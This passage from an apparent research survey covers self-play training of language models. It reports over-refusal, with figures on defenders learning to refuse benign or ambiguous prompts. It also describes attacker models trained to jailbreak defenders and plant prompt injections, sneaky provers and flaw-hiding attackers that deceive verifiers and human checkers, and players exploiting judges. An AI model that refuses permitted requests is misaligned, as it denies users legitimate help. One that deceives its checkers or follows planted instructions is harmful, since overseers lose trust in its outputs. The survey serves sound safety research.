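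Rewards and filters are also hard to separate. R-Zero uses its range from 0.3 to 0.7 both in the setter's reward and to filter the solver's data. A reward that gives every answer in a group the same score also removes the problem from training, just as a filter would.

Filtering also depends on having something to check. Pu and colleagues' agreement reward was stable because an interpreter had already rejected the ambiguous programs. R-Zero's questions are in ordinary language, and its filter relies on the solver's own agreement, which can't distinguish a hard question from a badly posed one. In all of Dineen and colleagues' runs, the share of questions whose stated answers were correct fell from 56–81% at the first iteration to 32–39% at the last. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, similarly finds that across the field, self-improvement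 works best with formal proof checkers, followed by program execution, learned judges, and lastly a model's own confidence. Chen and colleagues describe this ranking as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from base models of 4B to 8B parameters, many from the Qwen3 family, working on mathematics and short programs. Pu and colleagues used one 4B model throughout. Larger models should share fewer mistakes on easy questions, which would make agreement a more reliable sign of a correct answer. But they should also be better at finding the exploits that Wei and colleagues describe. None of these experiments measures which effect is stronger.

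## Training attackers and defenders together

Developers usually teach language models to refuse harmful requests by training them on a fixed collection of prompts. A model soon learns to handle those prompts, but people keep finding new ways around its training. Several groups have therefore trained a second model, the attacker, to write the prompts. The attacker learns to elicit unsafe answers from the original model, the defender, while the defender learns to answer safely, and a reward model scores both. This resembles self-play between a model that sets problems and one that solves them, except that the attacker's and defender's objectives conflict almost completely, as in a GAN.

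*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request, and the defender replies after seeing only the rewritten prompt. Each player reasons privately before writing. A classifier then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Both players' rewards update the same weights.

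### Refusing everything

A defender that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. If every training prompt is harmful, no other defender can score better, so training can converge to a model that is safe but useless, because it refuses harmless requests too.

Liu and colleagues motivate self-play with a theorem about a simplified game. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a refusal scores exactly 0. The attacker tries to lower the score and the defender tries to raise it. By the theorem, the defender's reply to every possible prompt scores at least 0 at any Nash equilibrium, so the reward model considers it safe.

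The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some equilibrium one prompt, possibly one the attacker never sends, gets an unsafe reply. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the score at −1. At an equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching, so the score must already be −1. But then the defender could raise the score to 0 by refusing everything, so this isn't an equilibrium.

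The theorem rules out unsafe equilibria, but it still allows useless ones in which the defender refuses every prompt. Constant refusal meets the theorem's condition because it scores 0 on every prompt. It can be an equilibrium strategy if there is at least one request to which no reply scores above 0, for example because any useful answer would be harmful. If the attacker always sends that request, the defender gains nothing by answering, and if the defender always refuses, the attacker gains nothing by sending anything else.

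The argument also assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, whereas a language model samples its replies. For prompts that the attacker doesn't send at equilibrium, the argument then limits only the average score. A model that gives an unsafe reply worth −1 one time in five, and otherwise a safe reply worth 0.5, averages 0.2 and passes. Liu and colleagues add that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training reaches one.

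### Benign prompts and wrong refusals

The usual fix is to mix in benign requests and penalise the defender for refusing them. In Self-RedTeam, half of the requests are benign, and the defender's main reward has two parts. If each part is worth 1 point, the totals are as follows.

| Prompt | Defender's reply | For harmlessness | For refusing correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
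| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Benign | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |

A defender that refuses every prompt gets the maximum reward of 2 each time if all the prompts are harmful. If half are benign, it averages 1, while a defender that can tell harmful prompts from benign ones averages 2. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's total, so the attacker also gains when the defender refuses a benign prompt. The attacker is also rewarded for keeping harmful requests harmful and benign ones benign, which preserves the even mix. *MAGIC* (2026) uses the same mix, but trains one player at a time while the other is frozen.

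This repair works only if the defender can tell harmful prompts from benign ones. Suppose the attacker disguises them so well that, to the defender, every prompt is equally likely to be either. Doing whatever each prompt asks then averages 0 and refusing everything averages 1, so refusing everything is again the better strategy.

Something like this happened with Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, it answered 98% of benign prompts worded to look harmful. After self-play without private reasoning, it answered only 53% of them, though it still answered 98.5% of ordinary benign questions. The model had learned to refuse prompts that were hard to classify, rather than all prompts. It answered 85% of the harmful-looking prompts with private reasoning, and 94% with extra supervised training on ordinary helpful answers. The Qwen models' answer rates fell much less. The largest, with 14B parameters,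 still answered 95% of these prompts without private reasoning.

The theorem also needs a small correction if answering benign prompts becomes a constraint on the defender. Liu and colleagues argue that it applies unchanged, but the proof relies on the defender's option to refuse everything, which the constraint forbids. The proof could instead use a defender that refuses harmful prompts and safely answers all others, but the theorem would then assume the ability that training is supposed to produce.

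The table has another gap, because a harmless but useless answer to a benign prompt earns full marks. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, score answers to benign prompts by multiplying their relevance by their detail, so a vague or off-topic answer earns little. Helpfulness on benign prompts stayed high in all their runs. Some over-refusal remained, and it grew with the attacker's strength:

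| Qwen2.5-7B defender | Success of disguised harmful prompts | Disguised benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.9% | 99.2% |
| Trained with a 7B attacker | 31.7% | 95.6% |
| Trained with a 14B attacker | 21.2% | 88.8% |

### Rewards that let the attacker learn

The attacker can find trivial solutions too. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a zero-sum game the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a proper refusal nor a useful answer. In the table above, gibberish in reply to a harmful prompt cuts the defender's total from 2 to 0, although nobody has obtained anything harmful. The paper's method, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker most when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one. The attacker therefore has to make the defender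 mistake one kind of request for the other, and it gains nothing from gibberish.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) defends the zero-sum design by arguing that it prevents degenerate solutions in which both players' objectives improve at once. This is true because two rewards with a fixed sum can't both rise, but the design doesn't rule out a defender that wins by refusing everything.

Paulus and colleagues also use separate models for the two roles, because an attacker that shares weights with the defender may learn to refuse as well. In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues found that attackers based on Llama-3.1-8B refused to write roughly 25% of their attacks, while those based on Qwen models refused at most about 0.1%. The risk evidently depends on how readily the starting model refuses.

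Even with a sound reward, the attacker needs a head start. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominates if both players start untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The attacker then learns nothing from any GRPO group in which every attack fails, much like a GAN's generator facing an overconfident discriminator. Training the attacker alone first avoids this. Disguised harmful prompts succeeded against the finished defender 22% of the time on average with this stage and 32% without it. The three runs without it varied widely, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

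In AdvGame, other design choices mattered more than whether the attacker was trained. Paulus and colleagues changed one part of the training setup at a time and measured how often two collections of attacks succeeded against a Qwen2.5-7B defender.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% |
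| Judge scores replies singly, not in pairs | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| No averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% |

The averaged weights belong to slowly updated copies of both models, and these copies write the prompts and replies for training. The studies of language-model judges did not test whether such averaging helps, but here removing it did the most damage. Training with single scores instead of paired comparisons made the rewards look better but produced a worse defender, probably because the two models had learned to exploit the judge.

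AdvGame training increased over-refusal in its Llama defender, which answered 99% of disguised benign prompts before training and 70% afterward. When Paulus and colleagues trained the same model with Self-RedTeam's public code, it answered 73%.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

An attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever works. Suppose it uses two attack patterns equally often, and one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 60%. Policy-gradient training compares each pattern with the 70% average, so it makes the first more common and the second rarer until the second almost disappears. The attacker's success rate rises to nearly 80%, but it now relies on a single pattern. As in a GAN, this mode collapse happens because the training objective doesn't reward variety.

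A defender that learns can reverse the trend, because once it resists the first pattern, the second earns more reward. *Active Attacks* (2025) uses this effect by periodically retraining the defender on the attacks found so far, which lowers the reward for repeating them. But the attacker can return to a pattern only if it still occasionally tries that pattern. If the second pattern's share has fallen to one attack in 1,000, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 attacks contain an example of it that training can reinforce.

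Making the attacker's choice of words more random does not help much. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three attackers against a fixed defender, GPT-4.1. A bonus for randomness raised the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request from 0.30 to 0.34, but the success rate fell from 84% to 73%. The wording varied more, but the attacks still relied on a narrow set of strategies. A 50% larger bonus made the text incoherent. A second method, which rebalances the updates to keep randomness steady, changed neither the distance nor the success rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the training signal has to reward variety in strategy as well as in wording.

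### More varied than what?

Liu and colleagues compared a self-play attacker with one trained against a fixed defender. The self-play attacker's attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure based on sentence embeddings. They also used GPT-4o to sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. The most common tactic accounted for 86% of attacks from the attacker trained against a fixed defender, but only 30% of those from the self-play attacker. This difference is easier to interpret than the embedding score.

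Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, seems to find the opposite. Following up Bullwinkel and colleagues' report of narrowing, Tava trained a 14B attacker and a smaller defender together in three runs, each with 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates. At the end, each attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 harmful requests. The average distance between attacks on the same request fell to 63%, 61% and 63% of its value before training. The share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original defender rose from at most 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%.

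In two runs, diversity rose before it fell, with early peaks 41% and 66% above its starting level. Part of the later fall comes from the attacks getting longer, since longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the attackers kept 68 to 72% of their initial diversity. Tava also chose when to stop after looking at interim results, which makes the stated margins of error too narrow.

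The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Liu and colleagues' main result compares two ways of training, while Tava compares each attacker with its own starting point. If both findings held for the same set-up and measure, an attacker that started with a diversity of 1 might end at 0.62 after co-training and at 0.53 after training against a fixed defender. Co-training would then slow the loss of diversity without preventing it.

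Liu and colleagues also compared a self-play attacker with its starting model, but found 4.1% more diversity rather than less, so the question isn't settled. A difference in how the studies measured diversity could explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues measured the spread of attacks over a set of requests, whereas Tava measured it among attacks on the same request. An attacker could vary its attacks more from one request to another while repeating itself on each one.

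The defenders also differed in how well they kept up with their attackers. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's success declined as the defender improved. In Tava's runs, the attacker's success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% in the early updates to about 40% in the last ones, so the defender wasn't removing successful patterns fast enough to force the attacker to look for others. Tava didn't run a comparison with a fixed defender, so these runs can't show what effect co-training had.

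### GPT-Red

OpenAI has trained attackers on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker whose training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. The attacker mainly attempts prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that another model reads while doing a job. The defender earns its reward by ignoring the planted instructions and finishing the job, so it can't earn that reward by refusing everything.

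In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rose when it found a new strategy, fell when the defender learned to resist it, and rose again with the next one. As with the oscillating rewards from co-trained judges, this pattern alone could mean either progress or a limit cycle. Wallace and colleagues checked the attackers for forgetting by testing saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers were almost always better against every version of the defender, including the oldest. The defender's resistance to attacks outside its training also rose fairly steadily. Neither would happen in a pure cycle, so most of the change was probably progress.

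Wallace and colleagues report that training against a single defender often narrowed the attacker to one class of strategy. Attackers trained against a fixed defender were also more prone to collapse and did worse against models they had not trained on. The paper gives no figures for these observations, but they agree with Liu and colleagues' comparison.

To address this, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. No single strategy works against all of them, so the attacker gains by probing each one first. In one run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that succeeded against one often failed against another. The researchers take this as a sign that the attacker tailored its strategies, but the attacks could also have failed because some defenders were harder to beat. They judged the variety of the final attacker's attacks by reading examples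 and report no diversity score.

### Populations on both sides

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) train four attackers to hide flaws in software changes and four defenders to review those changes. They say that a single attacker-defender pair collapses onto one strategy, after which neither side learns. They also say that the defender's reward keeps rising when the attacker stops improving, so, like a GAN's loss, it can't be used to measure progress. They therefore measure progress against an outside attacker and against past opponents.

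All the players share one frozen base model, and each has a small set of trainable weights. Every 50 rounds, a tournament removes the weakest player on a side and replaces it with an altered copy of a survivor or a blend of two. The ranking combines a player's results with how much its strategies differ from those of its nearest peer, so the group can stay varied even if each member specialises.

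The population also supplies the baseline for the policy gradient. Two players on the same side face the same task and opponents, and each one's advantage is its own reward minus the other's. Suppose two defenders earn 0.3 and 0.1 on a hard case, while the average over all cases is 0.5. Both would have negative advantages if that average were the baseline. Comparing them with each other instead gives the first an advantage of 0.2 and the second −0.2, so training reinforces the better review. At equal coverage, this rule improved the defenders' accuracy by 2.3 percentage points over a baseline taken from other tasks. It matched a baseline from repeated attempts by one player with half as much checking. These results don't measure variety.

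Studies have only poorly measured whether many opponents preserve more variety than one. Liu and colleagues include a comparison with a fixed defender but use only one adapting opponent. Tava reports a variety score relative to the starting point but has no fixed-defender comparison, and Wallace and colleagues use many opponents but do not score variety. It is also unclear how much a narrow attacker harms the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that a narrow attacker explains their defender's weaker results on unfamiliar attacks, but they did not test this.

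Existing diversity scores may not show how concentrated an attacker's strategies are. In two of Tava's runs, the attackers kept similar shares of their initial diversity, 64% and 62%. Yet in one, 79% of the successful attacks at the end belonged to a single family of strategies, while in the other they were spread over four families, none with more than about a third.

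## Provers, debaters and conversations: when messages stop carrying information

An attacker's prompts only have to change what the defender does. In other training games, messages have to be informative, because one model explains or argues and another relies on what it says to decide what is true. These games usually have a trivial solution in which the listener ignores every message, so the speaker gains nothing by sending useful ones.

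### Why an ignored message can be an equilibrium

A speaker knows whether a fair coin landed heads or tails, and a listener has to guess. The speaker can send one of two messages, A or B. Both players earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table gives their average payoff.

| | Listener guesses heads on A, tails on B | Listener always guesses heads |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker sends A for heads, B for tails | 1 | 0.5 |
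| Speaker always sends A | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The players have identical payoffs and both do best in the top left cell, but the bottom right cell is also a Nash equilibrium. The speaker can't gain by sending better messages if the listener always guesses heads, and the listener can't gain by paying attention to the messages if the speaker always sends A.

Training can leave this equilibrium, but only slowly at first. If the speaker uses the informative code with probability p and the listener follows it with probability q, the payoff is 0.5 + 0.5pq, so the speaker's gradient with respect to p is 0.5q. When the listener follows the code only 1% of the time, this gradient is a hundredth of its maximum, and noise in the policy gradient estimate can easily hide it.

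The good equilibrium disappears when the speaker and listener have conflicting interests. Suppose the speaker instead earns 1 whenever the listener guesses heads. If A makes that guess more likely than B does, the speaker sends A every time, so A carries no information about the coin. The speaker's messages can be useful only if the listener can check them, as it could with a photograph of the coin.

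### The order of play in prover-verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds a training game on this idea. The verifier is a limited but trusted network that answers a yes-or-no question. Its loss is −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The more powerful but untrusted prover sends the verifier a message. The prover's loss is −log of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes", whatever the correct answer is. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

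The goal is a verifier that is complete, meaning that some prover can convince it of every true "yes", and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one. Whether the verifier has these properties at the game's equilibria depends on who commits to a strategy first and whether the verifier sees the question before committing.

| Order of play | Is a complete and sound verifier an equilibrium? | What can go wrong |
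|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits first, before seeing the question | Yes, and every equilibrium has one | Nothing |
| Both commit at once, before seeing the question | Yes, but other equilibria exist | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover commits first, then the verifier, then both see the question | No | The prover's messages reveal nothing |
| Verifier sees the question before committing | Not necessarily | The verifier adopts a fixed answer that happens to be right |

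The prover's loss function explains the third row. Suppose "yes" is the correct answer half the time. If the messages reveal the answer, the verifier might give "yes" a probability of 0.99 when it is correct and 0.01 when it isn't. The prover's average loss is (0.01 + 4.61)/2, or 2.31. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time, and the prover's loss is 0.69. A prover that moves first therefore does best by sending messages that reveal nothing.

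A verifier that moves first has the opposite incentive. It can commit to accepting only valid proofs, and the prover's best reply is then to supply them whenever they exist. This is a leader-follower solution with the verifier as leader. Working out how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues trained with ordinary alternating updates and then tested the result.

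In their simplest task, the prover receives a bit and can send the symbol 1 only if the bit is 1, and the symbol 0 only if it is 0, so either symbol proves what the bit is. It can always send any of several other symbols, which prove nothing. Anil and colleagues proved that simultaneous gradient descent reaches the reliable protocol from any starting point where both players give every permitted move some probability. (For the proof, they add a small term that keeps the verifier from becoming completely certain.) The equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover exists here too, but training doesn't get stuck there, probably because the symbol 1 is informative from the first step.

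In their other task, the verifier has to report the colour of a small plus sign hidden in a 10 × 10 image, but can process only part of the image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus when its colour supported the prover's case, and otherwise to send the coordinates of the most convincing other patch.

The verifier could have been highly accurate during training without being sound, by learning a "tell", a quirk of the prover's messages that happens to go with the right answer. To check for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still accepted every true claim and no false ones. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated accepted every claim, true or false. Both tasks were very small, however, and their designers had made sure that a short, checkable proof existed.

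### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models that solve grade-school mathematics problems. The prover writes out a solution, and a smaller verifier scores how likely it is to be correct. One model plays two kinds of prover under different prompts. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover should write wrong ones that do. Each round has three steps:

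1. Train the verifier from its initial weights to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The solutions come from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover from its initial weights with PPO, in both roles, against this verifier.
3. Add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's data and begin the next round.

Only the data carry over from one round to the next, and the mixture works like a replay buffer. Because both players' weights restart each round, they can't cycle the way a GAN's do, although a cycle could in principle persist through the data.

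The verifiers became harder to fool. To attack the verifier from each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers with three kinds of reward. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4. The verifiers also got better at picking a correct solution from a set in which half were wrong.

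The relative size of the two models mattered:

| Verifier's compute, relative to the prover's | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers, poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Stable improvement over the rounds |
| Equal | Strong provers, poor legibility, no gain in the verifier's robustness |

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, while one as large as the prover may be too easy for the sneaky prover to predict. They can't rule out that these runs would have succeeded with other training settings.

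The choice of reward also affected stability. In the version that worked best, any solution with a below-average verifier score earns −1, whether or not it is correct. A correct but unconvincing solution from the helpful prover can therefore earn less than a convincing wrong one. An alternative reward puts correctness first by giving a solution the verifier's score if it fits the prover's role and a fixed penalty if it doesn't. This reward is closer to the theory, but training with it went worse. Between rounds 1 and 3, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to succeed instead of more. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the errors. If so, the style was the kind of giveaway that Anil and colleagues warned about.

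The goal was legibility, meaning how easily a reader can check a solution. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover for correct answers alone, its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually unintelligible, and the contractors made more mistakes. The final helpful prover from the prover-verifier game was about as legible as the original model and much more accurate. It was still less accurate than the prover trained for correctness alone, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They think they may have overestimated this tax, because one model could reason without having to be legible and a second could rewrite its reasoning for readers.

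The contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds. This suggests that the method produces a more skilful deceiver as a by-product, though the result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The experiments cover one fairly easy type of problem, and every training problem had a known answer. Known answers keep the players from settling on a shared mistake, as a solver can when it is rewarded for agreeing with itself.

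### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) states its main finding in its title. The debaters' win rate could not have shown this improvement, because a model debating a copy of itself averages one win for every loss, however good its arguments become. Judge accuracy on questions with known answers measures progress from outside the game, like the fresh discriminator that tests a GAN.

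Earlier debate experiments used favourable conditions. Kirchner and colleagues point out that in most of them, the debaters argued over questions about a story and relied largely on verified quotations from it. A verified quotation resembles the symbol 1 in the simple prover-verifier task, because a debater can't fake it.

Long chains of reasoning are harder to check. In recursive debate, debater A splits a problem into smaller claims, debater B picks one to dispute, and they then debate only that claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how this can fail when A splits the problem so that exactly one claim is wrong, but neither debater can find it with any feasible amount of computation. Arguments about whether a large number is prime can have this form. If B has to pick one of 100 claims at random, B misses the error 99% of the time. B would also be unable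 to find a flaw in a sound argument, so the outcome of the debate is little evidence of who is right.

The paper proposes that B estimate probabilities instead of finding the error. With one undetectable error among 100 claims, B can give each claim a 99% chance of being right. No feasible test would show that estimate to be wrong, yet if the claims are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%. A can therefore no longer establish a conclusion just by hiding the faulty step. The proof covers which strategies succeed, but it doesn't establish that gradient training would find them. Under the original rules, though, the misleading strategy wins, so no improvement to the optimiser could fix that failure.

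### Language drift

Messages can also stay useful to the partner while becoming useless to everyone else. In the coin game, sending B for heads and A for tails earns as much as sending A for heads and B for tails, provided the listener uses the same code. The payoff therefore doesn't favour the code people would understand. When models rewarded for results move away from ordinary language in this way, it is called language drift.

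The agents in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) learned to negotiate from a collection of human negotiations. They got much better deals when training rewarded the outcome as well as the likelihood of human-like text. The paper left open how their language could become more varied without diverging from human language.

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to play a game in which crewmates discuss which player is the imposter and then vote. When the constraint that kept the models close to natural language was too weak, they began to produce random tokens after only a few iterations and stopped improving. When all the crewmates trained at once, they sometimes learned to say nothing, so that only the imposter spoke and everybody voted against whoever had spoken. Silence was highly informative while the imposter kept talking, but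 an imposter that learned to stay silent would have left the crewmates with nothing to base their votes on.

One remedy was a stronger language constraint. Another was an extra loss that trained the models to keep predicting the text they observed in the game. This loss preserved their language ability and helped their own messages follow the patterns in that text, which should make the messages easier for independently trained players to understand.

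Language can drift even without a second player. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) examines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't score the wording of the reasoning before the final answer. The paper reports that leading models increasingly use non-standard and sometimes illegible language, and gives an example from a small Llama model in which even the meanings of terms had shifted. Kirchner and colleagues' prover became unintelligible under the same kind of reward, despite a small KL penalty. The cause in both cases seems to be that the reward depends only on the result. Adding a reader that has to follow the text, such as Kirchner and colleagues' small verifier, makes the reward depend on the wording too.

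### Conversations between untrained partners

Two copies of a trained model can also fall into repetition when they talk to each other. This may look like a GAN's cycle or mode collapse, but the mechanism is different. The copies have no opposing objectives, and their weights don't change during the conversation. Only the transcript changes, as each reply becomes part of the input for the next. Gradient penalties and learning rates don't apply because no training is taking place, and a new conversation starts with the same model.

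Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes conversations between two copies of the model, given prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to mutual gratitude and cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per transcript. One transcript contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, where an attractor is a state that a system tends towards from many starting points, and said it had not aimed for this in training.

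Conversations with later Claude models ended differently. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models.

| Model | Common end state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Cosmic affirmations and symbols | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
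| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The spiritual state disappeared entirely from the 4.5 generation onwards, but something repetitive usually replaced it. When each message can be predicted from the one before, the conversation contains almost no new information, whether the messages are emoji or well-formed sentences about saying goodbye.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tested whether other models have characteristic end states too. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, converted the messages into embeddings, and subtracted each topic's average embedding. Conversations between copies of the same model began in a shared region and moved towards a region typical of that model, whatever the topic.

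Ko and Geiping's separation score is weaker evidence than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's end points. They treat values above 1 as a sign of separation, but the average squared distance already includes the spread of both sets of points, so the score can't fall below 1. Two identical clouds of points would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2. The repeated runs are more convincing because selected models returned to similar regions with three different random seeds. A similar pattern also appeared when the copies had neutral roles instead of sides to defend.

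Different models also influence each other. Across 17 pairs, the two models' final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model talked to its own copy. The effect ranged from 68% for two small GPT models to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Claude Haiku, which often comments on the conversation itself, made its partners do so more often.

One proposed explanation for the Claude results is that each copy slightly amplifies the other's tendencies. A tendency that grew by 10% with every message would be 17 times as strong after 30 messages. This explanation can't be complete, because the opinions in Ko and Geiping's neutral conversations settled at a level typical of each model instead of becoming steadily more extreme. A single model can also become repetitive. Ko and Geiping cite earlier work in which one model repeatedly paraphrased a text and ended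 up alternating between two versions.

A model's training history affects how its conversations end. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026) compares saved versions of OLMo, an open model, from different stages of its training. Late in supervised training, all five test conversations ended in word-for-word loops. Preference training made the conversations more varied, but late in reinforcement learning, four out of five consisted of short meditative phrases. With only five conversations per version, the post is better evidence that the end state can change during training than of what effect each stage has.

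Outside direction helps, but not reliably. When Anthropic let the copies of Claude Opus 4 end their conversation, they typically ended it after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase. But in about 13% of automated safety tests, the model reached that phase within 50 turns even though it had a specific task or role. In the forum post, two copies of GPT-5.2 began by discussing climbing and ended by sending each other the same sentence about gym grades. In a freer conversation, a long list of forbidden habits kept the exchange natural at first, but by turn 22 the copies were again designing a decision procedure.
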